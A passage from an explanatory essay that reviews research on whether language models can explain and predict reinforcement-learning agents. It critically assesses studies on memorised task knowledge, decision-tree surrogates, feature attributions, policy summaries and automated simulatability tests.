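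GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 explained each failure. All three are older than the strongest models of late 2026. For Frozen Lake, the prompt gave the last two states and the action between them. For Lunar Lander, it gave the last 50 steps, with eight numbers for each state. Short prompts contained little else, and long ones also included the task's documentation. The three models wrote 546 explanations in all.

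The researchers then disguised Lunar Lander by removing its name and reversing the order of the numbers in each state. This version produced another 132 explanations. GPT-5 scored every explanation on six measures, judging correctness by comparing the explanation with one provided by a person.

Short prompts scored better than long ones overall. The gap was widest for conciseness and following instructions, probably because long prompts led to long answers. Correctness changed less, and for Llama 3.2 it was higher with the long prompt. The documentation is public, so the two larger models may have already known most of it, while Llama 3.2 may have had more to gain from reading it. That would fit the recall explanation, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

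When the task was disguised, correctness scores fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1, while the other scores mostly held steady or improved. The judge found GPT-5's and Llama 3.2's explanations more concise and more helpful, even though they were less likely to be right.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drew on memorised knowledge, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the trajectory. The evidence is weak because they report the differences only in charts, without significance tests, and with 44 failures per model a small difference could easily be due to chance.

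GPT-5 may have favoured its own explanations when judging, which makes the ranking of the three models unreliable. This matters less for comparing the original and disguised versions, because GPT-5 judged both and the correctness score for its own explanations still fell on the disguised ones. One author also compared all the scores with their own assessment and found the judge mostly reliable. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues call this a plausibility check because nobody else repeated it.

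The disguise was mild, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not have stopped the models from using what they already knew. The paper doesn't print the disguised prompt or mention any change to the action names. If the prompt still included "fire main engine", a model could easily have guessed that the task involved a spacecraft.

Even a clear fall in correctness would have two possible causes. A model that had been reciting a standard story about crashed landers would do worse without the task's name, but so would a model that had been reading the trajectory carefully, because it would have lost useful information. In one crash shown in the paper, the craft's angle goes from 0.51 to 2.06 radians (about 29 to 118 degrees). Anyone who knows that this is a spacecraft near the ground can see that it has tipped over, but 2.06 is much harder to interpret without the name.

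The result therefore modestly supports the claim that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relied on knowing what the task was. It doesn't show that they ignored the trajectory, and it reveals almost nothing about whether any of the models understood the particular agent. In the paper's Frozen Lake example, the agent stands next to a hole, moves right and falls in. A reader can explain that from the two grids without knowing anything about the agent's habits.

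### Why task knowledge is still evidence

A language model interpreting an agent's history should use what it has learned about the task. For example, the short Frozen Lake prompt doesn't mention that the ice is slippery. If the agent tries to move down but slides to the right and falls into a hole, only a model that recalls this rule can explain what happened.

Slippery ice can also make good decisions look foolish. In the printed example, the agent is at the left edge of the grid with a hole immediately to its right. A slip moves the agent at right angles to the direction it chose, so going left, into the edge, is the only choice that can't put it in the hole. An observer who didn't know about slipping might think an agent pushing against the edge was broken, when it was avoiding the hole.

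Prior assumptions matter most when there are few observations, and some researchers build them in deliberately. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model writes a new model of the agent for each situation. Each agent model assumes that the agent acts efficiently and keeps its beliefs consistent with what it has seen.

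The mistake is to keep an assumption after the trajectory has contradicted it. Bayes' rule shows how soon a reader should give it up. Suppose a reader meets a new robot in the building with the signs and thinks the odds are 99 to 1 that it is a careful robot rather than a red-floor robot. On a red floor where the sign points right, the robot turns left. A careful robot would do this 5 per cent of the time and a red-floor robot every time, so the odds that it is careful fall to about 5 to 1. After a second such turn, the odds are about 4 to 1 that it is a red-floor robot, and after a third they are about 80 to 1.

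A reader who started at 9,999 to 1 would need only four such turns to favor the other hypothesis. A reader with strong prior knowledge can therefore still learn about an unusual agent, provided that it gave that kind of agent some probability at the start. Experimenters could count how many contradictions a language model needs before its predictions change, and compare that count with the number given by Bayes' rule. Overall accuracy does not show when the predictions change. When GPT-4o's accuracy stayed flat as the evidence grew, Gusmão and colleagues suspected that the model was still relying on prior knowledge, but a flat average can have other causes.

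### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A model that "knows the task" may have memorised the standard solution, or it may work out a solution from the rules in the prompt. It can do either without looking at what the agent did. The table shows how changing the experiment should affect an ideal predictor of each kind, compared with one that infers the agent's habits from its history.

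| Change to the experiment | Memorised solution | Solution worked out from the rules | Habits read from the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a consistent flaw | Wrong wherever the flaw shows | Wrong wherever the flaw shows | Right once the flaw has appeared |
| Two equally good agents have different habits | Same prediction for both | Same prediction for both | Different predictions |
| The prompt gives the actions new labels | May use the old labels | Still right about good agents | Still right |
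| The prompt gives new dynamics, and the agent has adapted to them | Wrong where the best action has changed | Still right about good agents | Still right |
| The prompt contains another agent's history | No change | No change | Less accurate |

**Flawed agents.** Okcu and colleagues used a statistical method to infer the goals of gpt-oss-20b, a small language model that made many mistakes in a maze. The method predicted fewer than half of the model's moves in new states, and only 29.2 per cent when the model moved without reasoning first. It predicted an optimal planner's moves much more accurately. Scores for near-optimal agents may therefore be a poor guide to how well an observer would predict flawed ones. However, some of the difference may come from randomness in the language model's choices, which no observer could predict.

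Gusmão and colleagues tested language models as observers but excluded cases where incorrect actions replace some of the observed ones, so their results don't show how the models would perform on such records.

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents with similar success rates can follow different sequences of actions. Trained agents can also differ in this way. In DeepMind's ToMnet study, some memoryless agents followed the wall on their left and others the wall on their right. An observer could tell which kind of agent they were watching from a few steps along a wall, but not from knowledge of the maze alone.

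Research on chess shows that this sort of information can improve predictions. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses a small statistical model for each skill level. It finds the model that assigns the highest probability to a player's moves so far and uses it to predict the next move. The paper reports that this is more accurate than taking the most confident prediction from any of the models. The players were people, but the design would also suit trained agents of different strengths.

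Games of rock, paper, scissors provide the best evidence that language models can read a particular player, because knowing the rules doesn't reveal what an opponent will do. Wang and colleagues' scripted players followed arbitrary rules, so the models that recognised them can't have relied on working out good play. Language models are biased towards certain moves in the usual version of the game, so Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, and GPT-5 still outscored people.

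One of their mathematical models of GPT-5's play also estimates its beliefs about its opponent. By the last round of each 40-round game, the estimated beliefs favoured the opponent's true level of sophistication more than chance would, and they were more accurate than those estimated for people. This evidence is indirect because GPT-5 never stated its beliefs, and the opponents were programs. But a language model that played the same way against everyone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

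An experimenter could relabel the actions in MountainCar so that 0 means "push right", 1 means "push left" and 2 means "no push". This would be a useful test because some of the models Lu and colleagues tested already misread 0 as "no push". If the prompt explained the new labels, mistakes would suggest that the model was relying on what the numbers usually mean. If the prompt didn't explain them, a careful reader could still work them out from how the velocity changed after each action.

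*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disguises Frozen Lake more thoroughly than Suntharamoorthy and colleagues disguised Lunar Lander. It writes the agent, goal, holes and safe squares as A, B, C and D, to encourage a language model to learn how the game works by playing it. The model in that study plays the game, but an observer could receive its trajectories in the same form.

Removing a task's name and changing its symbols may hide different kinds of knowledge. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) measured how well a small Qwen model could predict text descriptions of a game's states. Frozen Lake was among the environments whose states were much less familiar to the model. A language model might therefore know a famous game's rules from written descriptions but still be unfamiliar with its grids. New labels can also make a task harder for any reader, so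 a fair test would measure how much the same change lowers performance in a newly invented game.

**New dynamics.** Suppose the engine in MountainCar were three times as strong, adding 0.003 to the velocity at each step. Gravity never subtracts more than 0.0025, so the car could drive straight to the flag. A model that had memorised the usual solution would still expect the agent to go left first for a run-up. A model that used the new formula would expect the agent to go right, but it could predict this without seeing any of the agent's moves. Changing the dynamics can therefore reveal a memorised solution, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the agent.

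A case study in *GLOVE* (2026) shows something similar in a language model playing Frozen Lake itself. After the researchers changed the game without telling the model, it at first kept following its earlier experience. It began exploring again once a separate program had updated that experience. The outdated information was in the prompt rather than memorised in training, and one example can't show how often this happens.

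If a language model predicts an agent just as well from another agent's trajectory, it has learned nothing specific to the agent it is predicting. *BehaviorBench* (2026) makes a related comparison with people's financial trades. In a test on 100 digital wallets, one method predicted trades better as it saw more of a wallet's own history, while a method that drew on other wallets' records improved little. This suggests that a person's own record contained useful information, although the two methods differed in other ways.

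By contrast, in *Words or Deeds?* (2026), Pilli and Nallur predicted people's decisions after demanding conversations and found that replacing the people's replies with random text made little difference. Their predictor evidently relied little on what those people had said.

Another option is to remove part of the history. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) trained networks to predict a simulated player's choices among four options, with and without the rewards in the history. With rewards, a LLaMA model gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 68 per cent. Without them, it gave about 62 per cent, still far above the 25 per cent expected by chance, even though the player had used the rewards to choose. Good predictions were therefore weak evidence that the network had learned how the player made its decisions.

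Swapping histories is informative only if the two agents behave differently. Two near-optimal MountainCar agents that start in the same place produce almost interchangeable histories, so swapping them would barely change the language model's predictions, even if it had read the histories closely.

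## Explanations that help people predict an agent

Even after reading a trajectory closely, a language model may write an explanation that doesn't help its reader predict the agent. The table shows three invented explanations of step 25, when the MountainCar agent pushed left while the car was still drifting right.

| Explanation | Does it sound right? | Is it true of this agent? | Does it help a reader predict the agent? |
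|---|---|---|---|
| It was slowing down so as not to overshoot the flag | Yes, to anyone who drives | Almost certainly not, since the run ends at the flag | No |
| The network's weights gave "push left" the highest score | Hardly | Yes | No |
| It pushes the way the car is moving, and reverses the push just before the car stops | Yes | Roughly | Yes |

Researchers can test how good an explanation sounds by asking people, or another language model, which of several explanations they prefer. They need some access to the policy to check whether an explanation is true. They have to give it to readers and score the readers' predictions to find out whether it helps them predict the agent, which is a test of simulatability.

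### Copying the agent with a decision tree

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran all three kinds of test on one method. They first built a surrogate model, here a decision tree that imitates the agent, instead of giving a language model the raw trajectory. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. For MountainCar, a tree with a single question might output "push right" if the velocity is above zero and "push left" otherwise.

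The simplest way to build such a tree is to record some runs and fit the tree to the agent's actions, a method called behaviour cloning. The resulting tree often fails when it drives the car itself. Because it copies the agent imperfectly, it eventually steers the car somewhere the agent never went, such as against the left-hand wall. The recorded runs contain no examples from there, so the tree is likely to make another mistake.

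Zhang and colleagues use a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the missing examples. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, set out the procedure:

1. The agent controls some runs, and a program fits a tree to its actions.
2. The tree controls the next runs, and the program records the states it reaches.
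3. The agent supplies the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The program adds these answers to the data, fits a new tree and goes back to step 2.

Zhang and colleagues describe their explanations as based only on observed states and actions. But DAgger has to query the agent for its actions in states it might never have reached by itself. Someone with only recorded trajectories would have to use behaviour cloning instead, which Kohler and colleagues found less effective than DAgger on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

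To explain an action, the program follows the tree from the first question to the action and keeps only the questions along that path. The path goes into a prompt with a description of the environment, a note on how to read the path and a few worked examples. A language model then writes the explanation in ordinary English, without further training.

### Searchers, rescuers and GPT-4

The main test was a search-and-rescue game on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic treats the victims. Scripts controlled both agents, so the researchers knew the reason for every move. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, while "search" agents explore every room first. "Fixed" agents repeat a set pattern of movement and ignore rubble, victims and unexplored rooms.

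GPT-4 explained the agent's current move, then used its explanation to predict the next one. It wrote the explanation with access to the tree's path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or neither. The table shows how often it predicted the next move correctly.

| Agent | Kind of state | Tree's path | States and actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Long-term goal | 80% | 65% | 55% |
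| Rescue | Short-term goal | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescue | Ambiguous | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Search | Long-term goal | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Search | Short-term goal | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Search | Ambiguous | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Fixed | All | 40% | 65% | 35% |

A short-term goal is one the agent will achieve on its next step, such as clearing the rubble beside it. A state is ambiguous if the current move would make sense for both a searcher and a rescuer but their next moves would differ. Each percentage for the searchers and rescuers comes from 20 states, so one answer changes it by 5 percentage points. GPT-4 was also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

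The biggest difference was in the ambiguous states of the "search" agent, where GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 20 with the path and once out of 20 with the raw states and actions. Without the path, it assumed that the agent would put rescue first. Because of how the states were chosen, an observer who always made that assumption would get every ambiguous "rescue" state right and every ambiguous "search" state wrong, an average of 50 per cent. GPT-4 averaged 87.5 per cent over the two agents with the path, 42.5 per cent with the raw states and actions, and 55 per cent with neither.

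The path therefore gave GPT-4 information about the agent that it had not inferred from the examples. But the tree used all the data collected during imitation, while the prompt contained only a sample of states and actions, so GPT-4 might have inferred the strategy from a full history.

The path led to fewer correct predictions than the raw examples, 8 against 15, when a "rescue" agent had a short-term goal. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Zhang and colleagues think the path did worse because it includes only the questions behind the current action, and so contains little about what the agent will do after achieving its goal. They suggest adding the current observation to the prompt. However, the same problem should have affected predictions about the "search" agent, for which the path scored 80 per cent. A searcher's path contains questions about one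 room after another, which may have helped GPT-4 predict where the agent would go next.

A correct prediction didn't always come from a correct explanation. When given the raw states and actions of the "fixed" agent, GPT-4 predicted 65 per cent of its moves but never gave the right reason for them. It had detected that the agent moved north and south, and that it couldn't go further north from the top row. When given the path, GPT-4 explained the strategy correctly 80 per cent of the time but predicted the agent's moves correctly only 40 per cent of the time.

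An explanation could also be partly wrong and still lead to good predictions. For "search" agents with long-term goals, the explanations based on the path gave the right destination only 25 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 predicted 95 per cent of the next moves correctly. Several rooms can lie in the same direction, so a reader who has the wrong room in mind may still predict the right step.

### What people predicted and what they preferred

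Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people from a university. Each participant watched an animation of an agent without knowing its strategy, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Some explanations came from the path, some came from the raw states and actions, some were a plain template version of the path, and some were written by a human expert.

People predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with the raw-data explanations, the template or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4, 14 and 18 times as high, though the paper's main text and appendix differ on which ratio belongs to which comparison. Even the smallest ratio is a large effect, since multiplying the odds by 4 would take someone from 50 per cent correct to 80 per cent. Some of the improvement over no explanation may have come from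 having a second try, but that doesn't apply to the comparisons between explanations.

Accuracy did not differ significantly with the human expert's explanations. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of explanation were equally good, because one led to a correct prediction and the other to a wrong one in only 16 cases.

In a separate task, participants said which of two explanations was more helpful, but their preferences were a poor indicator of how well they predicted the agent's behavior.

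| Path-based explanation compared with | Which led to better predictions? | Which did people prefer? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from raw states and actions | Path | No significant difference |
| Template version of the path | Path | Path |
| Human expert's explanation | No significant difference | Human expert's |

Some participants liked the raw-data explanations at least as much as the path-based ones, even though they said in interviews that the raw-data explanations didn't fit the agent's strategy. Their reason was that these explanations could have been true of another agent. Asking participants only which explanation they found more helpful would not have revealed the advantage of the path-based ones.

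The researchers also checked the explanations for hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. GPT-4 hallucinated much less when it was given the path. Giving it the raw states and actions instead sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it neither, apparently because it was more cautious without any information about the agent's behaviour.

Hallucinations had no significant effect on how well people predicted the agent's next move. This can happen when the false detail is irrelevant to that move, such as the wrong location for a victim the agent is ignoring. The same detail might matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the agent.

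Zhang and colleagues' data are too uncertain to support their conclusion that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. The odds that participants reported a hallucination were 1.6 times as high when there was one, but the margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 10 times. Participants could have been worse than chance at spotting false statements, or quite good at it.

GPT-4o also ranked the explanations by comparing them with a factual account that a program had written from the agent's script. It usually put the path-based explanations first. In Pac-Man, however, when GPT-4 wrote the explanations, GPT-4o ranked those written without any information about the agent's behaviour as the most correct 40 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the path-based ones.

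### True of the copy, false of the network

A path through the tree accurately describes how the tree produced an action, but it may be wrong about the agent. For example, the one-question tree for MountainCar gets step 25 wrong, so a language model that described the tree perfectly would mislead its reader about that step.

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the original agent. Kohler and colleagues made roughly 40,000 surrogates of trained agents, using trees, simple formulas and small networks, among other forms. On simple control tasks, the surrogates almost always earned as much reward as the originals. On simulated robots and Atari games, they earned less on average. Even a surrogate that earns the same reward may choose different actions. For example, two agents could reach the flag in the same number of steps but reverse their pushes at different moments.

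The surrogate must also copy the right agent. Kohler and colleagues print a very short policy for MountainCar, which calculates a score for each action from the position x and velocity v and takes the action with the highest:

left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

At step 25, these are about 0.13, −0.51 and 0.38, so this policy would push right. Lu and colleagues' agent pushed left in the same state. An explanation of one good policy can therefore be wrong about another, even in a task this simple.

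The formulas also show that a policy can be readable without being understandable. Anyone with a calculator could use the three lines to predict this policy's next push, but they contain no reference to a hill or a run-up. Kohler and colleagues estimate simulatability without human readers by measuring how long a policy takes to choose an action and how much space its code occupies. By these measures, a large tree can be easy to use for one decision, since a reader follows only one path, but hard to understand as a whole.

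A tree can pick the same actions as the agent for different reasons. On CoinRun's training levels, a tree that looked for the coin would imitate the agent as well as one that always went right, and DAgger would not help choose between them. A language model given the first tree would write that the agent was heading for the coin.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not match how an agent makes decisions, but argue that a rough account can still be useful, just as people get by with rough ideas of what other people and pets are thinking. That is a reasonable defence if the reader wants to predict the agent in familiar situations, but a weaker one for safety checks, which mostly concern unfamiliar situations. Their search-and-rescue agents were also easy to copy with a decision tree, because they were scripted to follow rules about rooms, rubble and victims. A trained network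 may not follow rules that fit neatly into a tree.

A written explanation can serve as a surrogate for the agent if someone turns it into rules, because an experimenter can run the rules and count how often they match the agent's action. The rule "if there is an obstacle in front, turn" is easier to check than the description "the agent is careful near obstacles". *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) presents a system that turns explanations into rules and uses the rules to evaluate and improve the explanations.

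### Explanations from inside the agent

Researchers who have the agent's network can work without the surrogate. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each part of the state contributed to the agent's action. They gave these feature attributions to language models along with the state, the action and a description of the task. The tasks were Lunar Lander and Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

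Explanations were scored on soundness (whether the logic was consistent) and fidelity (whether the explanation agreed with the attributions). Suppose a lander fires a side engine and the attributions show that the lander's tilt mattered most. An explanation about its height would have low fidelity, even if height would have been sensible to consider.

Step-by-step prompting often produced reasoning errors. For larger models, the researchers added a search in which a language model criticised an explanation, rewrote it and scored the result, then continued from promising versions. This improved soundness by an average of 23 per cent and fidelity by 17 per cent. Smaller models improved more with further training on examples, by 58 per cent in soundness and 52 per cent in fidelity. Some improvement from the search is unsurprising, because it selected explanations using a language model's scores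 for soundness and fidelity, which the final evaluation also measured. However, people also scored the results.

Another language model's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, which suggests that researchers can automate the scoring. It doesn't show that the explanations help anyone, because a sentence that lists the attributions in order could have perfect fidelity without helping a reader predict what the lander will do next.

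*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model tools for investigating the agent. The system uses five copies of GPT-4.1 with different jobs. One turns a user's question into a request for the right tool, and another explains the result. Of the other three, one writes code, one checks that the code does what the user asked, and one works out how to fix it when it doesn't.

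The tools help answer different kinds of "why" question. One calculates feature attributions. Another breaks down the agent's expected reward by what earns it and when. A third simulates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In MountainCar, for example, it might show that the car would have stalled if the agent had pushed right from step 25. This result comes from the laws of motion, so it doesn't depend on correctly guessing the agent's reasons.

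Users can also ask what would have happened if the agent had been more "conservative" or "aggressive". The system translates the word into a number α and adjusts the agent's actions:

new action = previous new action + α (agent's action − previous new action)

Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in a set of tanks at the right level. Suppose the agent raises a pump from 2 volts to 4 and keeps it there. The conservative version, with α at 0.5, goes from 2 to 3 and then 3.5, while the aggressive version, with α at 1.5, jumps to 5 and then drops to 3.5. An engineer might instead use "conservative" to mean keeping the tanks well away from overflowing, and then the system's answer would be accurate but wouldn't address the engineer's question.

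The system matched questions to the right tools 96.7 per cent of the time. Choosing the right tool is a necessary first step, but this figure does not measure how well a user could predict the agent afterwards. The system also needs much more than an interaction history, including the trained agent, the code for its reward and a simulator of its environment.

### Summarising a whole policy

Many readers want to know how an agent generally behaves, not why it made a particular move. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) have a language model summarize an agent's whole policy from its trajectories. Most of their agents were trained with reinforcement learning, unlike the scripted searchers and rescuers that Zhang and colleagues used.

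A program first translates each observation and action into words, such as "turn left" or a description of where the door is. GPT-4 Turbo then receives 50 translated runs with their rewards and writes ten summaries. Another program converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, averages these lists, and picks the summary fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues chose one from the middle because they found that the closest summaries tended to be general and the furthest tended to be full of details.

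The agents acted in small grid worlds. Three of them were in a world where the task was to unlock a door. The first could see well ahead and succeeded in 93 per cent of runs. The second saw only a three-by-three area and succeeded in 77 per cent. The third acted at random and never succeeded. The language model described the second agent as reacting only to nearby objects and tending to follow the wall on its right. It described the third agent's behaviour as unstructured and didn't attribute a purpose to it.

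To check the language model's summaries, six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent they assessed and wrote their own summaries. The researchers broke all the summaries into separate points. A point scored 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. If an expert made six points and the model's summary matched four and partly matched another, its recall would be 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Average recall over six agents was 0.81. The experts also judged the model's points that they hadn't made. Precision, the share of the model's points that they accepted, averaged 0.82.

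These scores show that the summaries usually agreed with what an expert could see. Some of the agreement may come from points that would be true of any competent agent. For example, one summary described the agent opening a red door before a blue one, which its world requires, and another described the agent avoiding lava. A stricter test would check whether the experts accepted the same points about a different agent in the same world.

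Another 192 people compared the text with video highlights chosen by an established program. After watching a longer video of the agent, 75.5 per cent thought the text was better for understanding its overall behaviour. Several said they could read in the text why the agent acted as it did, but had to work this out for themselves from the highlights.

For each of the three door-opening agents, the participants then saw either a text or a video summary and picked out the agent from three short clips. They did better than guessing with both text and video, and there was no significant difference between the two for any agent. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident in their choice, but not significantly more accurate. This extra confidence would be harmful if the summary were wrong.

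The published version, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to Crafter, a survival game in which a single run can be too long for the prompt. The program splits a long record into parts, and the language model summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. This makes long histories manageable, but a rare action left out of an early summary can't reappear in the final one, even though an agent's unusual behaviour in a few states may be what a reader most needs to know.

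Picking an agent from three clips is also easier than predicting its actions. A reader who knows only that one agent is random can recognise it at once but cannot predict what it will do next.

### When a language model stands in for the reader

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants. In this procedure, called automated simulatability, a language model reads an explanation and predicts what the explained system will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model can predict well while making little use of the explanation.

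The researchers studied programs that sort text into categories, not reinforcement learning agents. One program reads a short biography and names the person's job. A language model had to predict the program's answer, with or without various kinds of explanation. They chose the test questions so that the program was right on half of them.

A language model that ignored the program and always gave the correct category would score 50 per cent. On several sets of texts, language models scored above 70 per cent when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. To score 70 per cent, a model has to predict at least 40 per cent of the program's mistakes, so some of the texts the program got wrong were evidently hard for the language models too.

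Explanations added little to these scores for three of the four language models, while the fourth, Llama 3.1-8B, showed a different pattern. Sometimes the content of the explanation made no difference. For biographies of dentists, doctors and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it, but the language model's average score was 71.2 per cent with either. Poché and colleagues suspect that the models mostly did the sorting task themselves, but note that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused.

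An earlier study had tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score best by revealing what the labels mean. They wrote one that only matched each label to its category name, such as "surgeon", and it beat every real method they tested despite containing nothing about how the program worked.

The language models in this study had at most about 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might behave differently. But Zhang and colleagues' results with GPT-4 show a similar pattern in an agent. In the ambiguous states of the "rescue" agent, GPT-4 predicted 80 per cent of the moves with no information about the agent's behaviour and 85 per cent with the path, a difference of one answer in 20. The path added little because GPT-4 predicted rescuer behaviour by default.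 With the "search" agent, the same method raised the score from 30 to 90 per cent, so testing only rescuers would have made the explanations look nearly worthless.

Poché and colleagues recommend that tests include more cases where the program makes mistakes. For an agent, the equivalent is to include more moves that a reader wouldn't expect. In an efficient MountainCar run, guessing that the agent will repeat its previous push is right about 98 per cent of the time, so a perfect explanation could add only about 2 percentage points. If half the test questions were about reversals, that guess would score 50 per cent, and a perfect explanation could raise the score to 100 per cent.

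They also recommend comparing real explanations with one that only gives away the answer. For an agent, this might be "it is about to push left", which would let the reader predict the next step perfectly without understanding the agent. Testing the reader on other states or swapping in an explanation of a different agent would expose this.

A cheap test of this kind can reject an explanation that adds nothing, but an explanation that scores well still needs to be tested with people. A language model may know the task much better than the person who will read the explanation, and so get less from it. It may also use a long list of rules that a person would give up on. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate how helpful explanations of agents' failures were, which is cheaper still but doesn't require the model to predict anything.
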